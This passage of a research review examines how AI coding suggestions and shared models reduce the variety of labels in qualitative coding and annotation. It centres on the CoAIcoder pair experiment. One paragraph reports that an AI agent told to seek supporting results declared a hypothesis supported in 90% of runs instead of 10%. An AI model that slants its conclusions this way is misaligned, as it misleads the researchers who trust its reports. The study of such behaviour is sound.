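Neither formula applies directly to open coding, because there is no true value to estimate and a team collects codes instead of averaging them. The loss in open coding is like the one in the interview example, where a theme that the model misses never enters the codebook.

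### Anchoring

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, cite a study of demand forecasting in which people tended to average their own prediction with an algorithm's. A simple model of anchoring does the same thing with a weight $w$ on the suggestion:

$$\text{final answer} = w \times \text{suggestion} + (1-w) \times \text{own answer}$$

Suppose two annotators would rate a comment 2 and 6 on a seven-point scale. If both see a suggestion of 5 and give it half the weight, they answer 3.5 and 5.5. The gap between them halves, the variance falls to a quarter, and their average moves from 4 to 4.5. If they had seen different suggestions, say 1 and 7, they would have answered 1.5 and 6.5, which are further apart than their own ratings. Anchoring makes ratings more alike only when people share the anchor, so coders who use separate models may not converge,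 even if each is just as suggestible.

A coder cannot move halfway towards a code like "uncertain about the future", so anchoring in open coding probably works by making coders stop searching early. Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, argues that a good first suggestion reduces the motivation to look for alternatives, and that people who stop at the same good suggestion converge. On this account, better suggestions may reduce variety more, because coders reject bad ones and keep thinking.

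Mikeda adds that users can easily judge whether a suggestion is well made, but cannot judge whether a colleague would have ended up with the same one. The paper is theoretical and draws mainly on studies of writing and idea generation, and Mikeda presents its claims as hypotheses. One of them is that early stopping may be more common when the task is fixed than when it is open-ended. Coding a given passage is closer to a fixed task, so if Mikeda is right, coders may stop early more often than novelists do.

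### Saving effort

Even a coder unaffected by anchoring might accept a suggestion to save time. Castro and colleagues model this as a trade-off between effort and fidelity, meaning how closely the output matches what the person would have produced alone. Each person's preferred output is a point on a line, and preferences across the population follow a bell curve. The AI's default output is the population average. A person can accept the default, spend effort telling the AI what to change, or do the task alone with a fixed amount of effort. Everyone picks the option with the lowest total loss, which combines effort with the squared distance between the output and their preference.

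In Castro and colleagues' model, people with common preferences accept the AI's default output because it is close enough to what they want. People with less common preferences put effort into steering the AI, and those with the most unusual preferences work without it. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI, the outputs have a lower variance than the preferences. The model assumes that the AI has perfect information about the population and that every user chooses rationally, so homogenisation can occur without a flawed AI or careless users.

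Many coding tools offer a label that the coder can only accept or reject. This is the limiting case of the model, in which explaining a preference to the AI takes too much effort. People then accept the default whenever its squared distance from their preference is less than the effort of working alone. If that effort is set to 1 and distances are in standard deviations, everyone within one standard deviation accepts, which is about 68% of people. Yet the variance falls by only about 20%, because the people who reject the default contribute most to it. Measuring variance alone would therefore greatly understate how many people now gave the same answer.

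People change their output most when their own answer is only just close enough to the default for them to settle for it. Suppose the AI suggests "uncertain about the future" for the interview with the biology student. A coder who had "interest in medicine" in mind would probably still write that, because the suggestion is plainly about something else. A coder who had "torn between two careers" in mind might accept the suggestion. The codes most at risk of being lost may therefore be those similar to the suggestion, which differ from it in ways that matter but don't seem worth the effort of typing.

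Users may also fail to notice a bias in the default. In the model, a small shift in one direction brings the default closer to nearly half of the users and takes it further from the rest, so users' overall satisfaction hardly changes. But everyone who accepts the default moves in the same direction. A coding team could likewise be satisfied with a tool that biases its whole codebook.

The model assumes that people know what they would have produced alone. A coder who sees a suggestion before thinking about the passage may never form a preference to compare it with. In that case, the model probably understates the narrowing. The model also treats all outputs as equally good, which suits differences of interpretation much better than mistakes.

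### A model trained on a colleague's codes

A classifier suggests only codes it has already seen, so training one on the first coder's work can shrink the team's list of codes. In a hypothetical example, two coders working alone each write 12 codes. After merging synonyms, they have 4 codes in common, so the team has 20, including 8 that only the second coder wrote. If the second coder instead uses a model trained on the first coder's work and accepts its suggestions in place of some of those 8, the team ends up with fewer than 20 codes.

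| Second coder's own codes replaced | New codes from the second coder | Distinct codes in the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 of 8 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 of 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 of 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 12 |

The model may well improve the second coder's coverage by helping them spot passages where the first coder's codes apply, but the team already had those codes. If each coder uses a separate model, no codes pass between them through the models, and the total should stay near 20.

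Retraining a shared model can also skew how often the team uses each code. Suppose the first coder labels ten similar answers, six as "leadership" and four as "teamwork", and the model can't distinguish the answers, so it ranks "leadership" first every time. If the second coder labels the same ten answers and always takes the top suggestion, 16 of the 20 labels are "leadership", and that code's share of the training data rises from 60% to 80%.

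Castro and colleagues analyse a loop in which each new version of an AI learns from what people produced with the previous one. If everyone has to use the AI and preferences lie within fixed limits, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. If people can opt out, the variance of outputs never falls below some positive level. In simulations, the people with the most unusual preferences stop using the AI as its outputs become less varied, and their unaided work then brings variety back into the training data. Coders who can always type their own code can opt out, and if some of them do, the theory predicts that the range of codes will narrow but not collapse completely.

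### How diversity changes as more people use the AI

So far everyone exposed to the AI has used it, but in most groups some people do and some don't. Nguyen and colleagues derive an equation for the collective diversity of such a mixture, that is, the average dissimilarity of two outputs drawn from it at random. If a share $x$ of people use the AI, both outputs come from unassisted people with probability $(1-x)^2$, both come from assisted people with probability $x^2$, and one comes from each group with probability $2x(1-x)$. Weighting the average dissimilarity in each case by its probability gives

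$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x) D_{HA}$$

where $D_H$ is the diversity of unassisted outputs, $D_A$ is the diversity of assisted outputs, and $D_{HA}$ is the average dissimilarity between an output from one group and an output from the other.

Suppose that $D_H$ is 0.60 and $D_A$ is 0.40. The results then depend on how different assisted work is from unassisted work:

| Share of people using the AI | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
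| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversity if $D_{HA}$ = 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.608 | 0.575 | 0.40 |
| Diversity if $D_{HA}$ = 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In the first case, a little AI use raises diversity slightly, because the few assisted outputs are unlike the unassisted ones. Diversity peaks when one person in six uses the AI and returns to 0.60 when one in three does. In general, diversity rises at first if $D_{HA}$ exceeds $D_H$. A general language model might meet this condition, but a classifier trained on a colleague's codes probably would not, so the second case is a better guide to its effect.

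The equation describes large groups. In a team of two where only one coder uses the AI, the only comparison is between assisted and unassisted work, so the expected dissimilarity is $D_{HA}$. With the first set of numbers, that is 0.65, higher than if neither or both used the AI. But a high $D_{HA}$ isn't necessarily desirable, since it may come from the length or style of the AI's labels.

How heavily people rely on the AI matters as much as how many use it. Nguyen and colleagues treat assisted work as a blend of human and AI outputs, weighted by the AI's influence. In this simplified model, diversity is the same whether everyone uses the AI and takes its output a fifth of the time, or only a fifth of people use it but copy it every time. Real coders don't accept suggestions at random, however, and they may accept most of them on the passages where their own readings would have differed.

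The equation also assumes that using the AI doesn't change it, so $D_A$ and $D_{HA}$ stay fixed however many people use it. This is reasonable for a language model that nobody retrains during the project. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, when group members chose for themselves whether to use such a model, their groups' diversity was close to the equation's predictions. If a shared model learns from the team, each accepted suggestion changes the next ones, and all three quantities may drift over time.

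### When convergence is a gain and when it is a loss

Convergence is a gain when the differences it removes are noise, such as misclicks. The gain is most likely where pooling the team's answers would have added little. In split coding, for example, one person codes each item, so the AI need only be more accurate than that coder, not more accurate than a pooled answer. Pooling also adds little when all the annotators make the same mistake, because averaging does not remove a shared bias. Page also notes that diversity adds little to easy problems, or to jobs such as house painting where ability is easy to define.

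Convergence is a loss when the text supports several readings and the team's purpose is to collect them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, a paper on statistical research, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) argue that variety is productive when researchers choose their methods, because it explores more of the possibilities, but that researchers need discipline when they draw a verdict from the results. When Alizadeh and colleagues told an AI agent to look for results that supported a hypothesis, the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. The agent could choose its conclusion because the results varied widely and no fixed rule determined how to interpret them.

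Qualitative coding has a similar dividing line, when the team settles its codebook. Before then, the analysis loses something if a suggestion replaces a defensible code. Afterwards, differences in how coders apply a code such as "leadership" are mostly a nuisance, and a tool that reduces them helps. But persistent disagreement can be a sign that a definition is bad, and a shared suggestion would hide that disagreement.

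Subjective annotation doesn't fit this division, because the list of labels is fixed but people legitimately differ over which one applies. Suppose 40% of annotators would have called a joke offensive, and a shared suggestion of "not offensive" brings that down to 10%. The majority label stays the same, and accuracy against it goes up. But anyone who uses the data to study how opinion divides, or to train a model to predict it, will underestimate how many people find the joke offensive.

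## Tests of the models alone: how varied are their suggestions?

The common-signal theory assumes that every coder gets much the same suggestion, which may not be true. An LLM picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request in different ways, and a team could also give each coder a model from a different company. Either would weaken the common signal if the answers differ. Researchers can check whether they differ without any coders, by putting the same question to models many times and comparing the answers.

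### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had more than 70 LLMs answer each one 50 times. They report results for 25 of the models in detail. They measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave the same one, word for word.

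The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. If each model had its own stock of answers, all 50 would have come from one model. Jiang and colleagues warn that using a mixture of models may not bring real variety, because the models' training overlaps. If they are right, giving Alice one LLM and Bob another would do little to keep their codes different.

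Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the baseline used to judge similarity. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score 0.1 to 0.2, though they give this only as a guide to the scale. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score far higher than that even if their ideas differ. Using answers that Jiang's team had shared with them, Schaeffer and colleagues found that when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the method used to tell ideas apart. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs did so even with a setting meant to increase variety, so some real repetition remains.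 But the lowest average similarity that Jiang and colleagues report between two models, 0.71, is about what two answers with different ideas would score.

Counting ideas is more informative here than averaging distances. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The other metaphors, such as sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and glaciers, were each rare, and many came from five models that often gave several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85%, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.9. These answers are like a coding tool that shows one suggestion per passage, while the answers with several metaphors are more like a tool that lists five.

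Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Rewording the request also made the answers somewhat more varied. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, averaged over all the topics. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant.

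### Are people any more varied?

Neither study included a human comparison group. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from online workers but left them out because they suspected that LLMs had written most of them.

Wenger and Kenett (2025) make a better comparison in *We're Different, We're the Same*. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 LLMs. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, another for a chain of words in which each follows from the last, and another for ten words as unrelated as possible. For the statistics, they kept one LLM from each of seven developers so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity. The LLMs individually did as well as the people or better, but their answers were much more alike than the people's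 were. Telling the LLMs to be more creative narrowed this gap only slightly. Short lists leave little room for a shared writing style, so this is stronger evidence of shared ideas than similar paragraphs would be.

Still, a code has to fit a passage, so people coding the same sentence have less room to differ than people taking a creativity test, and the gap could be smaller in coding. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), which comes closer to the task, an LLM and three people each gave up to three codes to each of five interview segments. The LLM used fewer distinct codes, but the differences were small, and the paper describes the variety as broadly comparable. Five segments are too few to settle much, and even if the result holds, it shows only how varied one coder's codes are, not what happens to variety across a team.

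### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In annotation, a second model is useful if it gets different items wrong from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate. Using models from different developers should therefore make suggestions more independent, but choosing the most accurate model from each would make them less so.

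How much this matters depends on the size of the correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 forecasting questions, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. The paper gives a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. By Page's formula for a group's expected error, averaging three unbiased and equally accurate forecasters removes only 15% of the error variance at a correlation of 0.77, but more than half at 0.2. Forecasting may also exaggerate the problem, because a surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction, and labeling a text has no close equivalent.

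### The spread of human labels

A model could also make labels less varied by always giving the most common human label, even where people disagree. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment using 27 emotions and "neutral". GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each labelled every comment 40 times, at several levels of randomness. The researchers then compared the distribution of each model's labels with that of the human labels using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

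If people split evenly between amusement and annoyance and a model always answers "amusement", the divergence is 0.31. If people split evenly among three emotions and the model always gives one of them, the divergence is 0.46. The four LLMs averaged between 0.45 and 0.59. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on human labels from the same collection, averaged 0.30.

The LLMs were also poor at predicting which comments people would label differently. The correlation between the entropy of an LLM's labels and that of the human labels was 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. The LLMs did best with emotions that people name outright, such as gratitude, and worst with those that a reader has to infer, such as approval and realisation.

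Some of this gap comes from the design. Three to five labels give only a rough estimate of how a population would divide, so even a perfect model would score above 0. Inoshita and colleagues also deliberately oversampled comments on which no two people agreed, and they point out that resampling one model differs from asking different people.

Whether mixing models would help depends partly on the direction of their errors. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and Llama all used "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points too often, and a mixture of those three would keep that bias. But GPT-5.4-mini used "neutral" 12 points too rarely and Qwen used it 16 points too often, so combining those two would cancel much of the error.

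### People and models under the same rules

Comparisons like these can be unfair to the models. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) criticise an earlier study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling for comparing several LLMs with a single pool of crowd workers. A single pool will look more stable than several models, and nobody knows how stable several separately recruited pools would be.

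In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compare people and models on more equal terms. They took yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text is about taxes, and drew 100 texts from each. The three researchers and 13 LLMs applied the same written codebooks without discussing them. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed more with each other, their Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61, and alpha between researchers and LLMs ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 across all models except the oldest, Mistral 7B. On the other seven, alpha was 0.28 among the researchers and 0.29 to 0.44 between them and the same LLMs. A group of 165 crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the LLMs did.

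The LLMs also disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with the Gini-Simpson index, which cannot exceed 0.5 when there are only two labels. On the seven more reliable tasks, the index was 0.075 where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. This is good evidence that LLMs don't all choose the same labels. When they rewrote one vague codebook, alpha among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Much of the disagreement therefore came from unclear rules.

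Models can identify contentious texts without reproducing the human split. A figure of 0.250 is about what two dissenters among thirteen models would produce, whereas one person in three had dissented on those texts. The true human split is probably less even than that, since Nakamura and colleagues chose these texts because three particular people disagreed about them. But the gap is still wide enough to suggest that the models lean more heavily to one side.

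The thirteen models' coding could also be less varied than the humans', even if each model matches a human as often as another human does, because the models could match each other far more often, as the LLMs did in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. The benchmark of agreement between humans is somewhat low because the coders had no joint training. The researchers also drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, which may have made the rules easier for LLMs to follow.

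These results look more favourable than those of Inoshita and colleagues, but the tasks differed. In one study, many models each chose between two labels, and in the other, single models chose repeatedly from 28. A panel of different models may well be a better guide to human disagreement than one model run many times, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

### Whose readings do the labels favour?

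If LLM labels leaned towards one group's judgements, showing them to all annotators as suggestions would pull the others towards that group. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) looked for such a leaning in four datasets that record annotators' gender, race or education. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness with three prompts, producing 75,223 annotations.

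The models did not consistently agree more with any one group of annotators. They agreed more often with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more often with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. The differences were small, with estimated probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55. The amount of disagreement among human annotators about a text predicted a model's agreement with them far better than who the annotators were.

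That is reassuring about demographic bias, at least for broad categories such as "white" and "non-white" in English texts. But variety could still be lost, because a label can be equally close to men and women on average and still leave out a third of each group who read the text differently. The three models also mostly leaned the same way within each dataset, so swapping one for another would have changed little.

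### When LLM coders discuss

Human teams get some of their variety from argument, so several researchers have tried making LLMs argue. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, two copies of GPT-4o mini coded material from education, law, sociology and medicine, with five labels in each field. They first coded separately, then debated their conflicts for up to three rounds, wrote new rules where they agreed, and coded everything again. One pair debated whether "what about negative harmony" was a real question or a rhetorical one.

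Kappa between the copies was above 0.85 for every label, but their accuracy, measured by F1, averaged 0.68 and fell as low as 0.31. F1 penalises both missed and wrongly applied codes, and a perfect score is 1. The copies could therefore agree almost perfectly and still code poorly. Accuracy after discussion was higher where debates ran longer and lower where the copies resolved more of their conflicts. These are fairly weak correlations, but they don't support treating quick consensus as a good sign. The copies acknowledged each other's points and sometimes reconsidered their own, but they asked significantly fewer questions than human coders do.

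Giving the copies different personalities doesn't seem to fix this. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, 2025), LLM agents with neutral, assertive or empathetic personas coded dialogue together. Mixed personas delayed consensus in four of the six LLMs tested but did not robustly improve accuracy, and a single agent matched or outperformed the group in most conditions. An assertive persona may change how an agent argues without changing how it interprets the text.

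### Agents that choose their own methods

The strongest evidence that models' output is not always narrow comes from a task that gave them much more freedom. Alizadeh and colleagues had two AI agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT 5.5), test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the whole analysis from scratch 20 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 20 human teams drawn from 73 that had worked on the same question.

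The Claude Code runs fitted 1,058 statistical models, the Codex runs 359 and the human teams 342. Alizadeh and colleagues recorded 174 methodological choices for each model and calculated the Jaccard overlap between pairs of models. The median overlap was about 0.45 both for pairs of human models and for pairs of Claude Code models, so by this measure Claude Code was as varied as the people. Codex's models were more alike, with a median of 0.70. Although their methods varied, the agents produced estimates that were mostly close to the human ones.

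But only 10% of the Claude Code runs and 5% of the Codex runs included Eastern Europe in their data, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Some of Claude Code's variety also came from trying many versions of an analysis within one run, which is different from 20 analysts each preferring a different approach.

The median overlap between a Claude Code model and a Codex model was 0.55, which is lower than between two Codex models but higher than between two Claude Code models. Adding the second agent therefore adds variety for a Codex user but may reduce it for a Claude Code user. The number of different brands is a poor guide to overlap, so a team choosing suggestion models would have to measure it on its own material.

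### From suggestions to final labels

The effect of suggestions depends on how often people accept them, however varied the suggestions are. Suppose two coders use separate copies of an LLM that suggests one particular code 80% of the time. Both coders see that code on 64% of passages. If each accepts one suggestion in five, regardless of the passage, both accept that code on fewer than 3% of passages. If each accepts four in five, both accept it on 41%.

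The same model's suggestions could therefore be almost harmless in one team and dominate another's codebook. Coders might also reject a dull suggestion and look harder for a better one, or always take the first code from a varied list of five. Tests of models alone can't show how coders actually respond.

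## Experiment with coding pairs: one shared model against separate models

The most direct evidence on how coders respond comes from an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who tested their tool, CoAIcoder, with 32 pairs of novice coders. In two of the three AI-assisted conditions, both partners used one model that learned from them both. In the third, and in a control group without AI, neither partner's codes could influence the other's coding. Pairs who shared a model agreed more in their first round of coding and had fewer distinct codes. After the partners had talked, the study found no detectable difference in the number of codes.

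### From the interviews to the tool

Gao and colleagues first interviewed eight human-computer interaction researchers with one and a half to nine years' experience of qualitative analysis. Some already gave up variety to save time, without any AI. Three said a team can work faster if the lead coder writes a codebook and the others code from it. A postdoctoral researcher objected that this "sorts of restricts the categories".

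Four of the eight wanted AI to detect when two coders had labelled the same text differently. One imagined a system that would ask each coder for a reason and then bring the two together to talk. CoAIcoder only shows a list of codes when a coder asks for suggestions, and doesn't indicate that a partner has labelled the same sentence. Gao and colleagues expected an unfamiliar code in the list to alert the coder to a difference of opinion. But the participants believed that the AI had generated the codes, so they would have attributed an unfamiliar code to the AI rather than to their partner.

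The list of suggested codes comes from a small classifier, not an LLM, that retrains on the coders' codes every 10 to 20 seconds. Gao and colleagues built it with Rasa, a toolkit for making chatbots. The software saves each coded passage as an example of its code, and if two partners give one sentence different codes, the sentence becomes an example of both. Training takes at least about six seconds, and replacing the old model takes about four more, while a second server answers any requests. At the start there is nothing to suggest, and early lists can include codes that don't fit. In an illustration with restaurant reviews, a customer promises to come back for more pizza, and the list runs from "satisfied" (confidence 0.65) down to "poor service" (0.19). The software also treats synonyms as separate codes, so a partner's "intro" and "introduction" could both appear.

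### Four ways of working

The 64 participants were native English speakers with an average age of 25 and no experience in qualitative analysis. After about 15 minutes of training, each pair worked through three roughly 1,000-word transcripts of mock job interviews, looking for the candidates' good and bad qualities. In the first phase, the partners separately coded two transcripts for at most 20 minutes. In the second, they met for up to 40 minutes to agree on a codebook. In the third, they separately applied that codebook to the last transcript for at most 10 minutes.

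Gao and colleagues randomly assigned eight pairs to each of four conditions:

- A, no AI. The partners coded without suggestions.
- B, separate models. Each partner's model learned only from that partner's codes.
- C, a shared model used in sequence. The first coder finished both transcripts before the second began, so the second coder started with a model full of the first coder's codes.
- D, a shared model used at the same time. Both partners coded at once, and the model retrained on their combined codes three to six times a minute.

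Second-level codes are the finer labels that two of the researchers grouped by hand under first-level codes such as "Leadership". The averages for each condition were as follows.

| | A: no AI | B: separate models | C: shared, in sequence | D: shared, at the same time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kappa before discussion | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Distinct codes before discussion | 14.88 | 14.00 | 9.88 | 10.50 |
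| Second-level codes before discussion | 30.25 | 24.88 | 17.25 | 21.50 |
| Distinct codes after discussion | 6.00 | 7.88 | 8.00 | 6.13 |
| Second-level codes after discussion | 13.00 | 14.00 | 11.50 | 13.63 |
| Kappa with the agreed codebook | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Minutes coding the first two transcripts | 19.0 | 18.1 | 16.1 | 17.7 |
| Minutes in discussion | 31.1 | 29.6 | 27.1 | 23.3 |
| Total minutes | 57.3 | 54.7 | 49.4 | 46.6 |

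Before discussion, kappa was almost twice as high with a shared model as without one, but at 0.3 it still indicated poor agreement. Pairs who shared a model in sequence had a third fewer distinct codes than pairs without AI, and pairs who shared one at the same time had 29% fewer. Synonyms were merged before the codes were counted, so if the merging was sound, the partners lost ideas as well as alternative wordings.

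### How firm the differences are

For each measure, Gao and colleagues first tested whether the four conditions differed at all, and then compared them two at a time. Total time did not differ significantly (p = 0.082), and neither did discussion time or kappa in the last phase. Three measures from the first phase did:

| Measure | Overall test | Significant comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding time | p = 0.028 | C faster than A (p = 0.005) and B (p = 0.044) |
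| Kappa | p = 0.049 | D higher than A (p = 0.015) and B (p = 0.049) |
| Distinct codes | p = 0.046 | C fewer than A (p = 0.023) |

The gain in agreement is significant only for pairs who shared a model at the same time, and the loss of codes only for pairs who shared one in sequence, so no single condition shows the whole trade-off. The averages for C and D are so close that a larger study might well find both effects in both conditions.

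The statistically significant effects were large. Gao and colleagues' test compares each of the eight pairs in one condition with each of the eight in another, giving 64 comparisons. The pairs without AI had more distinct codes than the pairs in condition C in 54 of these, counting ties as half, compared with 32 expected by chance. With only eight pairs per condition, the test would usually miss a modest effect, so the non-significant results are weak evidence against smaller differences.

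The significant results are fragile too. Four conditions allow six comparisons on each measure, and the reported p-values are not corrected for this. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, would raise the p-value for the loss of codes to 0.14 and leave only the difference in coding time between C and A below 0.05. I would treat the loss of codes as plausible, especially since theory predicts a change in that direction, but it needs replication.

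The time savings need two adjustments. In C the second coder has to wait for the first, so a pair would need about 65 minutes by the clock, longer than in any other condition. The reported total of 49.4 minutes apparently counts only one coder's time in the first phase. The 20-minute limit also cut off four pairs, all of them using AI. This shortened the times for the AI conditions, so the real saving may be smaller than the reported one. Gao and colleagues suggest instead that the limit hid some of the benefit, because pairs without AI came close to it.

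Other choices could have shifted the counts. Gao and colleagues replaced four pairs who did not finish enough of the coding, would not collaborate or used very few codes (for example, labelling everything "Experience"). The paper doesn't report which condition these pairs were in. If most had shared a model, replacing them would have hidden part of the loss in variety. The paper also doesn't report whether the two researchers who merged the codes knew each pair's condition. Merging codes by hand takes a lot of judgement, and a few decisions per pair could account for much of a five-code difference.

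### Whether the loss lasted

The measured loss of code diversity came before the pairs' discussion, although the abstract warns that a shared model "might affect the final code diversity". After discussion, the conditions did not differ significantly in distinct codes (p = 0.64) or second-level codes (p = 0.74). The pairs in C started with the fewest distinct codes and finished with the most, going from 9.88 to 8.00 on average, while the pairs without AI went from 14.88 to 6.00.

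Discussion therefore reduced the list far more than the shared model did. Perhaps the model only removed codes that the partners would have dropped or combined anyway, which would have saved them some work with little loss. But six codes chosen from fifteen can be better than six chosen from ten, and the counts don't measure how good the final codes were. The two counts also measure slightly different things, because two of the researchers grouped the codes for the count before discussion and the participants chose their own groups afterwards. Some of the fall from 14.88 to 6.00 may just mean that the participants preferred broader groups.

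Coverage suggests which codes went missing. Before discussion, pairs without AI covered 86% of the merged codebook that Gao and colleagues built from all 32 pairs, and pairs in C covered 75%, but the difference was not significant. Pairs without AI later covered 77% of the merged codebook with an average of six codes, so if each code matched at most one entry, the codebook had no more than about eight first-level codes. The 11-point gap in coverage would then be less than one code. Most of the five codes that separated the two conditions were therefore either absent from the merged codebook or matched an entry that the pair had already covered. They may have been clutter or observations that only one pair made, and finding such rare observations is a good reason to have a second coder.

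Gao and colleagues also listed the seven most common first-level codes in each condition's final codebooks and found them rather similar. Leadership, weakness, hiring and introduction appear in all four lists. The overlap is only partly reassuring, because the interviews were about these subjects. The interviewer asks the biology student for "a time when you demonstrated leadership", so almost any coder would come up with that code.

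The labels grouped under these headings vary more. Pairs without AI wrote "Irrelevant reasons for hiring", "Poor example of overcoming weakness" and "Candidate's Vague Interest in Role". No label listed for the other three conditions is critical of a candidate's answer in this way, although the task was to find bad qualities as well as good ones. Pairs with separate models named some traits, such as "Indecisive" and "slightly impulsive". The lists for the shared-model conditions are mostly topics, such as "Leadership experience" and "Weakness". A count of codes would not show this kind of change, but one or two unusually critical pairs could have produced the whole pattern, so it is only a reason to investigate further.

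### Sharing, or AI as such?

The results from pairs with separate models are the best evidence that sharing a model caused the narrowing. These pairs also had AI suggestions, but their kappa before discussion was the same as without AI, and they had only 0.88 fewer distinct codes. If AI suggestions alone made coders converge, these pairs should have converged too.

This has stronger statistical support for agreement than for variety. Kappa was significantly higher in D than in B, a direct comparison of shared and separate models. Gao and colleagues report no significant difference in distinct codes between separate models and either form of sharing, although the averages differ by about four codes. Pairs with separate models also had about five fewer second-level codes than pairs without AI. That difference was not significant either, but it would fit the idea that a coder's own history encourages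 repetition.

Separate models also gave weak assistance here, because each learned from only one coder's labels in a session of at most 20 minutes. One participant in B was confused that "interest", the code that seemed right, had a score of almost zero while another suggestion had 0.9. Only one participant in B felt the tool made coding more efficient. Participants may have ignored the suggestions much of the time, but the paper does not report how often they accepted one.

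The result for B doesn't apply to two coders who each use their own ChatGPT session. In B, each classifier learned its codes from one person, so the two had no common source. Both ChatGPT sessions use the same LLM, although they would not pass one coder's particular vocabulary to the other.

In C, the narrowing must come mainly from the second coder, because the first coder's model is trained on nobody else's codes, as in B. Gao and colleagues do not give separate counts for the two partners, but an invented example shows how large the effect on the second coder could be. Suppose two coders with separate models write eight codes each and have two in common. Together they have 14 different codes, the average for B. If the first coder in C also writes eight, the second adds fewer than two new codes, instead of six, to reach C's average of 9.88.

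### What the coders noticed

Some of the convergence was in wording. A participant in D said, for example, that a partner might write "intro", and that the pair had realised "introduction" was more formal. Using the same word doesn't lose either partner's observations, and it saves them from having to settle the wording later.

Other participants described something closer to anchoring. One in C said that when an unneeded suggestion came with high confidence, "subconsciously, I guess you might try to incorporate it". The same participant did not always follow the suggestions, saying that the right words were often missing from the list and that typing a code by hand was better for an exact thought. Gao and colleagues noticed that some coders in C relied on the list and proposed fewer codes of their own, which fits the lower count.

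Partners in D worked at the same time but not on equal terms, because the slower coder kept receiving codes that the faster one had already entered. One slower coder saw a suggestion with a confidence of 0.9 that was "the code I would have written", and felt biased by it. If the coder would have written the same code anyway, the suggestion did no harm. But neither the coder nor the researchers could check this, because nobody recorded the coder's own choice before the list appeared.

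Gao and colleagues acknowledge that coders might have relied on the suggestions differently if they had known that some came from a partner. A novice might discount another novice's guess but accept the same words from a machine. In a team with a senior researcher, coders might instead accept that researcher's suggestion more readily than a machine's.

### The case for sharing

Gao and colleagues recommend a shared model for projects that are short of time, or that need counts as well as interpretation, where teams already accept less independence. They suggest separate models for work that depends on fresh perspectives, such as some research in psychology and anthropology. This division seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it because it included only one kind of material.

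Gao and colleagues also argue that a shared model improves the discussion, because partners who have seen each other's ideas in the suggestion list arrive with a better understanding of where they differ. Some participants' comments support this. One in D said that a partner had coded "just the main points", and that seeing those points helped with understanding the text. But the study did not measure the quality of the discussions. Discussions were on average eight minutes shorter in D than without AI, which was not a significant difference. A shorter discussion could mean that the partners understood each other sooner or that they had less to discuss.

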